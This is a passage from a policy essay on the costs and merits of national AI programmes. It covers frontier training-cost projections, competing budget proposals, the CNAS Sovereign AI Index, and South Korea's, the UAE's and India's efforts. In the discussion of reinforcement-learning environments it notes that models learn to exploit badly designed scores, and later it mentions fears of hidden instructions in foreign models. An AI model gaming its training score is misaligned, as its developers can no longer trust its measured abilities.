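| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Paying for the leading run in each of these four years would cost $11 billion, or about 2% of Leicht's total.

Even these projections may be too high for a single run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice and pays $2 to $3 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost between $140 million and $210 million, which many governments could afford.

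The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, but Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Other companies do seem to have exceeded that amount. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10^26.

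Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay. He says developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. A state's budget would have to cover these uses as well as the final training run, which is the cheapest stage of the work.

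### The price of leading and the price of following

Frontier training runs get more expensive every year, while any given level of capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Woodward and Rogoyski give a wider range for the leading edge, from 2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about sixfold a year.

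If a frontier run costs *C* today, then after *t* years:

- a new frontier run costs *C* × 2.4^*t*
- a run that reproduces today's model costs *C* ÷ 6^*t*

If the first run costs $1 billion, a follower could reproduce the model a year later for about $170 million. By then, the leader's new run would cost $2.4 billion, or $3.5 billion at the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. The leader would pay 14 to 21 times as much as the follower for a model a year more advanced.

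The same formulas give the cost of staying a fixed distance behind. A follower that is always *L* years behind pays the leader's current cost divided by (2.4 × 6)^*L*. That is about 7% of the leader's cost for a one-year lag and about 26% for a six-month lag, so closing the last few months of the gap is by far the most expensive part of catching up. Because the percentage is constant for a given lag, the follower's costs rise as fast as the leader's. If the trend continued, the follower's second and third models would each cost more than twice as much as the one before. After four more years, which the trend is far from certain to last, the leader's run would cost $33 billion and the one-year follower's $2.3 billion.

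The example assumes, among other things, that the price of computation stays constant. That price has been falling over the long run, and Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, faster than costs. A follower might therefore pay even less than $170 million, though it might pay more in a year of chip shortages.

The sixfold figure is also the highest of the common estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three others. Epoch AI found that the required compute halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the factor at about three, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed four in 2025. At these rates the copy would cost between $250 million and $350 million, still a fraction of the original's cost.

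A more doubtful assumption is that the follower knows the leader's methods, including those the leader discovered during the year. Leicht thinks this will become less true as companies reserve their best models for internal use or the US government. Followers would then be unable to distil those models and might not even know what they can do.

Some methods also improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run might improve it by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a handful of such methods account for the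 vast majority of the apparent progress in pre-training. If that is right, the sixfold saving overstates what a follower with a small budget would gain. The follower would also have trouble discovering such methods, because they look unimpressive in small experiments.

Finally, the $170 million covers only a successful run, not salaries, failed attempts or the compute for experiments. The leader collects the revenue that pays for its next run, so Abecassis and colleagues expect a fast-follower to need continuous subsidy.

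### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht offers his budget as an informed guess at the cost of matching the leading American companies. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Political compensation | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
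| Acquisitions of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Early compute, rented or taken from public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Sum | $486–511 billion |

The items add up to Leicht's total, but some of them are poorly supported. The first line pays for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, at $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip. Leicht got the number of chips by assuming that the project needs as much compute as one major American developer has scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might do more research. This assumption determines more than half of the budget, so an error in it would matter more than all the other errors combined. With half as many chips, the total would fall to about $350 billion.

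Leicht's $65 billion staff budget has arithmetical problems. He allocates $2.5 billion to seven founders, $10 billion to 150 senior researchers, $40 billion to 3,000 other staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would lose by leaving their employers, which adds up to $62.5 billion. He also puts the senior researchers' pay at $5–8 million a year each, or $3–4.8 billion over four years, less than half of what he sets aside for them. Correcting both problems would bring the staff budget to around $56 billion.

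By contrast, Leicht's energy estimate is too low. It allows $3 billion for electricity and $10 billion for generators and the grid. At the €0.07 per kilowatt-hour that Juijn and colleagues assume, 5.5 gigawatts running at 80% of capacity would use about €2.7 billion of electricity a year, so Leicht's $3 billion would cover little more than one year of full operation. Correcting this could add a few billion dollars, which hardly changes a total of $500 billion.

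The early compute would let researchers start before the new data centres open. It is expensive because the project would compete for scarce chips. Leicht's benchmark is the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. At that price, $25 billion would last 20 months.

The $80 billion for political compensation is the most unusual item. It would pay for protection against higher electricity bills, support for people the project harms, and payments to the regions that host data centres. Leicht calls the package "bribes", but adds that governments were considering some of this spending anyway. A programme could drop much of it in a country that welcomed data centres, but probably not if several elected governments had to defend the programme for four years.

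Leicht expects that, if things went well, the project would deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. He thinks this would help for about three months. The American companies turn their lead into sales and spend the proceeds on the next model, whereas the project would start with few customers apart from its own governments. He expects those governments to subsidise the project at first and perhaps to steer domestic companies towards its models. The $500 billion covers reaching the frontier and perhaps two years of staying there. The project could then pay for itself only if it sold enough, and Leicht considers building a frontier business even harder than building the models.

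### Why the cheaper proposals are cheaper

Juijn and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years, and their detailed estimate is €31.5 billion. Leicht's figure is more than ten times as large, even allowing for the exchange rate.

| | Juijn and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 years | 4 years |
| Blackwell chips | 400,000 | 3 million |
| Power, including cooling | about 0.6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts |
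| Chips and data centres | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people, €4.5 billion | about 3,150 people, $65 billion |
| Political compensation | none | $80 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | about $500 billion |

More than half of the gap comes from compute. Leicht wants 7.5 times as many chips and expects each to cost about 50% more because an inexperienced buyer would have to outbid others for chips and construction expertise.

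The proposals also had different leaders to match. Juijn and colleagues wanted to be competitive by 2026, and they used 2024 as their reference point, when xAI had just switched on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If the cost of the leading cluster nearly doubles every year, as Abecassis and colleagues project, a budget based on one year's clusters quickly goes out of date.

The two proposals disagree more fundamentally about pay. Both employ about 3,000 people, but Juijn and colleagues pay an average of €500,000 a year, while Leicht's ordinary technical staff cost about $3.3 million each. Juijn and colleagues expect good computing facilities and the mission of inventing trustworthy AI to attract people. Leicht also wants an inspiring mission, but he assumes recruits will compare the offer with shares in an American company that may soon be worth far more. Juijn and colleagues themselves mention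 that companies such as Google DeepMind offer leading researchers millions of dollars in equity, so €500,000 looks too low for the people the laboratory would need most.

Juijn and colleagues also differ from Leicht in their aim. They advise the EU against trying to beat American companies with the same methods and would spread the compute over three to ten research programmes, so their laboratory could succeed without producing the best general-purpose model. Leicht estimates the cost of only the approach that has already produced frontier models.

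The $20.6 billion in the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is the projected cost of one company's largest cluster in 2028. It excludes staff and the compute for other work, so it isn't a third budget. The blueprint's estimate for the leading cluster of 2026, $5.7 billion, is fairly close to the cost of one of the five campuses proposed by Juijn and colleagues, about €4.9 billion. Leicht's hardware budget would pay for about fourteen clusters at the 2028 price. The proposals therefore agree roughly on what a large cluster costs but disagree about how many a developer needs.

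On that question Leicht is closer to how the leading companies work, since they use compute for many things besides the largest training run. But his figure is for a state that insists on matching them. A state that accepted a model six or twelve months behind the frontier could spend far less, if it could still learn the leaders' methods.

### Money or know-how

Meta and xAI have had trouble despite being among the best-funded developers. Abecassis and colleagues write that Meta had abundant compute and data but appears to have struggled, partly because it had too few leading researchers. In June 2026 Leicht described Meta's Superintelligence Lab as still troubled by internal drama, while xAI was renting compute to Anthropic. Neither company had been short of chips for training. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimates of training compute all come from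 OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None comes from Anthropic, but about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

Two companies are a small sample, and both got closer to the frontier than any middle power's programme. Leicht also reads their troubles as a sign that they see no business case for being second-best. A government that wanted security more than profit might have kept going. Still, the two cases make it hard to believe that a government could reach the frontier just by spending enough money.

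Kaplan argues in his essay that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so the total compute of a training run is now a poor guide to how good the model is. Part of his evidence is a comparison between pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better), and an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

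The gains came from reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic now runs thousands of environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring). Designing them well takes skill, because a model will learn to exploit a badly designed score. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the companies measured loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test configurations. Small differences between companies are therefore unreliable, but the rise across Anthropic's own Sonnet models doesn't depend on comparing companies.

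Advocates of building can cite these points. If methods matter more than the size of the training run, a moderately funded programme with excellent researchers might compete, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. Abecassis and colleagues had already made a similar argument in 2025, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came close to the frontier for less money thanks to better design and a narrower focus.

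Sceptics can answer that a new programme lacks these methods. The leading companies discovered them with very large research budgets and have little reason to share them. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

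The public doesn't have access to the latest models. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on its index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. A programme that matched the best model on the market would therefore still be more than one such step behind the company that made it. The company could also be using its unreleased model to develop the next one. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

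The sceptics have the stronger argument about reaching the frontier independently. Kaplan shows that a developer can train an excellent model with a modest run once it knows how, but his remark about the importance of compute for research suggests that finding out how is expensive. The same evidence is encouraging for programmes that aim to follow at a distance. Knowledge that cost billions of dollars to discover can be cheap to use, so a follower's costs depend mainly on how fast the knowledge spreads.

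Technical know-how spreads mostly through people. Leicht calls hiring from the leading companies a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, because researchers bring techniques with them when they change jobs, and he thinks this is why no secret has lasted very long in the American companies. A public programme could recruit in the same way. But he expects poaching to become less and less effective, because companies are dividing their staff into separate groups that know less of each other's work, and AI agents reduce the number of people who need to know a secret.

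Some of these people have ties to middle powers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who left decades ago, and being highly cited doesn't imply experience with frontier training. But Juijn and colleagues cite figures showing that only 71% of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13% have left for the United States.

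Money can help reverse this, since researchers want high pay and plentiful chips, among other things. Leicht would begin with the founders, because he thinks good researchers judge a project by its leaders' research taste and their freedom to act on it. He would approach about seven people, guarantee their independence and let them recruit the rest. Before ordering most of the chips, a government could find out whether such people would join.

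## National programmes and the models they have produced

Most governments that fund AI have bought chips, adapted foreign open-weight models or trained smaller models of their own. They have not tried to match the leading companies, and their budgets have usually been far smaller than a frontier developer's.

### The Sovereign AI Index

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to its method note, a project qualifies if a government has backed it through a formal instrument, such as a law or contract, and has contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time. The government must also treat domestic AI capacity as an asset for security, the economy or culture. Its contribution must be worth at least $2 million for infrastructure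 or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where the budget is secret, CNAS judges the project's scale from its hardware, model size or reach.

CNAS set these thresholds low to avoid excluding poorer countries, so the number of projects is a poor measure of effort. A $250,000 dataset and a multibillion-dollar data centre each count once, and so does a project that exists only as a signed agreement. CNAS also leaves out ordinary purchases of API access and most research grants, so the index largely misses both AI imports and foundational research.

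The first version of a count of sovereign AI projects, from April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions (Chavez, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026). By the middle of the year, the total was 184 projects in 67 countries, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026). Governments launched 41 of these projects in the first half of 2026, and 80% of the new projects were for infrastructure, up from 62% in the previous six months. Forty percent of the countries have only one project.

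Money is much more concentrated than projects. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals include money that governments have announced but not yet spent, so they are better evidence of intentions than of results.

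Most of the infrastructure still comes from American companies. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but some of that rise may come from projects keeping their partners secret rather than working without them. CNAS points out that a government with a national data centre no longer has to rely on American cloud companies but still depends on American chips.

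About 63 of the projects develop or adapt models. CNAS says about 40% of these train a new network from scratch instead of starting with somebody else's parameters, but its project list shows only 21, or about a third. By either count, the number of from-scratch projects has more than doubled since the end of 2024. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has at least 40 times as many.

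Most of the other projects fine-tune a foreign open-weight model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Of the 25 projects that name their starting model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, now use them. A government that fine-tunes Llama still depends on Meta or another developer for a better starting model next time.

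CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier. South Korea has come closest to being an exception.

### South Korea's competition

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams to build national models. It planned to eliminate some at each stage and concentrate support on the rest. The ministry aimed for about 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

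One team's first model shows how modest the training runs were. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token. The company trained it on about ten trillion tokens, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for roughly 73 days, as CNAS records. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in pre-training at six times the active parameters times the tokens:

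6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24

That is a fiftieth of the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4–8 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the chips themselves, which SK Telecom bought with its own money. The model's successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and scored an average of 32.2 percentage points higher across 14 benchmarks, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026).

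Two teams left the competition in January 2026, and a startup called Motif Technologies joined. In August the ministry scored the four remaining teams out of 100. A quarter of the points depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international score that combines several benchmarks. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, ran a second set of tests covering mathematics, safety and Korean, among other things. The rest came from ten outside experts, 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public. The ministry published the best score in each part, which 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

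| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Best score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.5 (LG AI Research) | 28.75 |
| Heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| General public | 10 | 7.6 (LG AI Research) | 7.03 |

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which the ministry said placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry still eliminated Motif because the judges thought its model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Upstage advanced, although it did not come first in any of the five parts of the evaluation.

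The scoring method was reasonable for choosing a model for Korean offices but poorly suited to pursuing the frontier. Motif's result on the international index earned it only 2.4 points more than the average team, so slightly lower ratings from the experts and users could cancel out its lead. Yet the average team was well behind Motif on the index itself. The four-team average was about 38 if the ministry simply scaled the index to 25 points, as Motif's result suggests.

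The results are still impressive for a programme about a year old. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, whose ministry runs the programme, said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage. By October the government had conceded that its original target was becoming harder to reach. Officials cited Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, as the sign that competition had changed.

The government responded with a second programme, a frontier project starting in March 2027. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), possibly through a special company that would bring the country's best developers together. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data. The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the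 public could share in any profits, and the companies would have to match the investment with private money. Ryu said the companies in the existing competition had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take a pooled effort like this one.

The project is large by the standards of other middle powers but small next to an American developer. Its public funding would pay for less than three months of the computing power that Anthropic rents from xAI, and is about 0.7% of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a frontier programme would need. Matching funds might double that funding, but the comparison wouldn't change much.

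The project's stated rivals are the leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the best American ones, so catching up with them would make the project a fast follower. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the earlier competition had also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government to define its goal and schedule first. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and ministries would probably drop the national model once a better Korean one existed.

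The frontier project is part of a larger plan. President Lee Jae Myung proposed a further 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, for AI, chips and data centres in 2027 (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). On 2 December the National Assembly passed a total budget of 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government had requested (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The 4.7 trillion won the government wanted for the frontier project is less than 0.6% of the total budget.

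A cheaper scheme may do more to protect ordinary users from a cut-off. The science ministry's 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won (about $185 million) for "AI for everyone", a public service that offers chatbots and agents running on Korean models. According to an official in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026), the money would rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips and serve up to ten million people a day. If foreign chatbots became unavailable, the service would already have chips, software and users.

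### The Emirates, India and other large programmes

The United Arab Emirates has spent far more than South Korea. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites $148 billion in AI investments at home and abroad since the start of 2024. The money comes largely from sovereign wealth funds, and only a small part of it can have gone into the country's own models. According to Lawfare, Falcon, the country's best-known model family, was trained from scratch mainly on English-language sources, and one recent version took about 256 Nvidia H100 chips on Amazon's cloud.

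Much of the Emirati spending buys access and influence. The country invests in American companies and hosts American supercomputers, partly to give Washington reasons to keep supplying it. It tried to work with both the United States and China until 2023, when the Biden administration put it on an export restrictions list because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. The Emirates then cut back their Chinese partnerships and aligned their security standards with America's. Joshi concludes that their efforts deepened their reliance on Washington.

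Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It keeps government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates it. The data is therefore better protected than the service, which Oracle might have to suspend if the US government ordered it to.

India has 11 projects on CNAS's list, more than any other country. By early 2026 the government's IndiaAI Mission had pooled 38,000 chips, all from American suppliers. India's funding is spread more thinly than the Emirates'. Joshi reports that its sovereign AI sector has raised over $5.5 billion across 1,700 firms, an average of little more than $3 million each. India's models also have a different purpose. Sarvam, a government-supported developer, covers the country's 22 national languages in text and speech. Rural patients use its system to get medical advice and book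 appointments over WhatsApp, often on slow connections.

In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. The project uses Emirati money, and its data is subject to Indian law. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence" and thinks it is more realistic than full independence. The deal gives India another source of capital and a chip supplier other than Nvidia, though also an American one.

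| Country | Public money | Models | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $148 billion reported for AI at home and abroad since 2024 | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | American chips, cloud services and frontier models |
| South Korea | $3.5 billion planned for a frontier project, about $16 billion for other AI spending in 2027 | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2, Motif 3 | Nvidia chips, though two teams work with Korean chip designers |
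| India | A national pool of 38,000 chips | Sarvam, BharatGen | American chips and cloud services |

Saudi Arabia and Japan have also made large commitments. The Saudi state backs HUMAIN, a company that built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative. CNAS ranks Japan at the top alongside the Emirates on the basis of disclosed commitments, which may take years to produce models that anyone can test.

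Britain considered a national model and decided against it. *Against Comparative Advantage* was written by someone who worked on the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which concluded that "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test other developers' models. Britain also pays for domestic capacity. CNAS lists it with India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data.

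None of these programmes matches the American effort in scale. Stargate, a US data-centre project announced in 2025, has a planned investment of $500 billion, according to Chatham House. Only the Emirati total is of the same order of magnitude, and it includes money invested abroad. China is a more realistic comparison, because its developers have less compute than the Americans and still produce the best open-weight models. But even China has about 25 times as much AI compute as South Korea, by the EPIC and IDEAS count.

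### Smaller models and local languages

A model far from the frontier can still be the best tool for a particular job. Swiss public institutions trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the Canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

The case is good evidence for local adaptation but weaker evidence for training from scratch. Llama Scout has open weights and the canton could have run it on its own computers too, so confidentiality alone didn't require a Swiss model. The Ticino model's advantage was the quality of its translations, and some of that must have come from the fine-tuning. CNAS doesn't compare it with a version of Llama that had the same extra training, or with the best closed models, which a canton might not want to trust with confidential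 text.

Most regional-language projects adapt an existing model, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a family of models built by training Llama 2 and Llama 3 further on local text in traditional Chinese, according to Lawfare. A project to train a model from scratch for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic got about $560,000 from the Swedish government, although most of its costs are undisclosed. Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) and Chile's Latam-GPT serve regions whose languages and customs American developers have less reason to study.

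These projects can offer what general foreign models often lack, such as good text in languages that are rare on the internet, knowledge of local law and institutions, and a developer who will fix a fault that matters to only a few million people. It is unclear how long the language advantage will last, because each new frontier model tends to handle more languages well, and a company can add a language without help from the government concerned. The data may be a more durable investment than the model, because a government that has collected good Icelandic or Quechua text can reuse it to adapt whatever model is best next year. Yet only 9% of the projects in the index involve data, and only one in five governments has such a project.

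Specialised industries have a similar reason to build their own models. In the first half of 2026, South Korea started work on a model for shipbuilding and Taiwan on one for finance. Companies in these industries own data that they would not give to a foreign developer, and a small model trained on that data could outperform a large model trained without it. The benefit again comes mainly from the data and the adaptation, so developers can usually start from an open-weight model.

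### Steel and the case for a domestic fallback

*Against Comparative Advantage*, published in June 2026, accepts that middle powers should get frontier AI from the United States when they can. But it warns that American access may fail, and that open models may stop appearing or come only from China. It therefore recommends a state-backed laboratory whose models would improve on the best open ones without competing with the closed frontier, and would remain available if access were cut.

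The laboratory would bring together a country's scattered researchers and chips, with support from domestic companies that want to stay competitive. Those companies and the security services could use their private data to build specialised systems on the national model. Laboratories in several countries might later merge, but the proposal is to begin nationally because governments would find it easier to agree on the costs and benefits.

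The essay's main example is steel. The theory of comparative advantage holds that countries gain by specialising in the goods they can produce while giving up the least of other goods. In 1969 the World Bank applied it to South Korea and advised the country to make machinery instead of steel. South Korea had no iron ore reserves, was far from the main suppliers and had a small home market, while neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient steel producer. Because of this analysis, the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan for a new mill run by the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO).

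South Korea built the mill anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. In 1985 POSCO's production costs were lower than those of Japan's Nippon Steel and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. In a 1991 review, the World Bank acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage. Economists call this dynamic comparative advantage, meaning that a country's strengths depend partly on what it invests in, not only on what it already has.

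The example of the steelmaker POSCO is a fair reason not to rule countries out because of their present position. South Korea's AI competition is a smaller example, having produced a model in the world's top ten within about a year. But steel differs from AI in ways that make POSCO a doubtful guide.

Steel mills stay useful for decades and the leaders' methods change slowly, so a latecomer can learn the trade, but an AI model falls behind within months. AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, whereas steel doesn't help anyone design a better mill. Leicht argues that a permanent follower will never have good enough coding agents of its own to keep up with those compounding gains. If he is right, a country that starts late in AI may fall further behind even while it learns.

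Competition also works differently for AI models than for steel. Steel is expensive to ship, and governments can protect a new producer with tariffs until its costs fall. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so a national model slightly worse than Kimi K3 has little to offer most users, even at home. The government could order its agencies to use the national model, but they would then be working with a worse tool.

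POSCO is also a single case, chosen because the forecasters were wrong, so it doesn't show how many state-backed industries failed as forecast. POSCO succeeded by overtaking its rivals, while the essay proposes a laboratory that would deliberately stay behind the frontier. The better argument for such a laboratory is that it serves as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the country never becomes good at AI.

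According to the essay, open-source developers such as Arcee and Reflection will struggle to keep up with leading companies, which learn from how millions of customers use their products and can afford exclusive contracts for the best training environments. A new national laboratory would have the same two disadvantages, which would make it hard to stay ahead of the best open models.

### Leicht's objection to fast-followers

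Leicht argues that a fast-follower solves the wrong problem and doesn't justify the cost of a large national project, whether or not other countries keep access to the best American models. If the United States locks those models down and they decide economic and military contests, a follower is too weak to help, and the country building it can't see clearly what it is supposed to follow. If access stays open, a country is better off importing models and spending the money on using them well.

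His argument is a problem for part of the essay's case. *Against Comparative Advantage* calls for a fallback in fields where small differences in capability matter, such as defence and highly competitive markets, but those are where a model behind the frontier is most likely to lose. A weaker model is still better than none, and a country might face an opponent that also lacks frontier AI. But the fallback makes more sense in hospitals, tax offices and schools, which need a model that works but don't need to beat a rival.

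A supplier might also restrict access only partly, by raising prices, limiting use, or giving foreigners each new model six months late. A national model helps with a delay only if it is closer to the frontier than the delayed imports. It also has to be better than the best open-weight model the country is willing to use, because otherwise the country could download that one. South Korea hopes to catch up with the Chinese open models, which on cyber tasks were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July. If it succeeds, its own model would be about as good as American models that arrive six months late. South Korea would gain more in work for which its government would never trust a Chinese model.

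By this standard, the events of June 2026 would not have justified a follower. Users who lost Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model, and no follower was close to Mythos in cyber security. A longer or wider cut-off would be different, but once it began it would be too late to build a laboratory. Leicht assumes in both cases that a government knows which situation it is in, but in practice it must decide before it knows.

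An example with invented numbers shows what a national model might be worth as insurance against losing access to imported ones. Suppose a country gains $20 billion a year from imported frontier models. Without them, it would gain $14 billion from a recent open-weight model or $15 billion from a national one. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year of losing the imports for the whole year, the national model adds 10% of the $1 billion difference, or $100 million a year on average. If developers have stopped publishing open weights and the country's ageing copy is worth only $8 billion, the national model adds $700 million a year. A $3.5 billion programme spread over five years would cost the same amount per year.

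The case for a follower therefore depends less on how likely a cut-off is than on whether good open-weight models will still exist when it comes. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the frontier matters less to many countries if open and fast-follower models stay competitive. That would help countries without a frontier developer, but it would also weaken the case for funding another follower, because they would already have many good models to choose from.

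The calculation leaves out bargaining. A country with a decent alternative can refuse a bad offer, and *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that national models will reduce American companies' power over prices. Leicht accepts that follower models weaken the Americans' leverage "a bit". His interview with 80,000 Hours suggests that a really good follower would weaken it more. Tom Reed proposed building open-source followers good enough to beat the Chinese ones, and asked why Washington would mind. Leicht replied that if a follower stayed about four months behind, any dangerous capability would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later, and the follower would threaten the revenue of companies worth a trillion dollars.

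A follower model good enough to worry Washington would have bargaining value, but it would also invite pressure, perhaps before it was finished. A weaker model would attract little attention and give little leverage, especially since American companies already compete with free Chinese models. The national models built so far are of this weaker kind, with the possible exception of Motif 3. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, rejects his choice between a moonshot and nothing and argues that middle powers should first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access.

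Leicht concedes most on confidential work. He agrees that a domestic model behind the frontier can give secure access where frontier capability isn't needed, and that it lets an organisation train a model on sensitive data without showing anyone how. For most confidential work, though, an open-weight model on a government's own computers would do the same. Training from scratch helps mainly when the government fears hidden instructions in a foreign model. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have good reason to worry about this, and much more reason than a canton translating its files.

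Leicht's argument is strongest against an expensive national project that promises security from a lockdown but delivers a second-rate model. It doesn't rule out cheaper followers, which he says governments should encourage if ordinary economic policy is enough. South Korea's first competition roughly fits that description, since it lent chips to companies that were already building models. The $3.5 billion frontier project is harder to defend on his terms because it costs much more and still aims only for the level of the Chinese open models. The best argument for it is that those models might stop being open.

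## Publicly funded research into new AI methods

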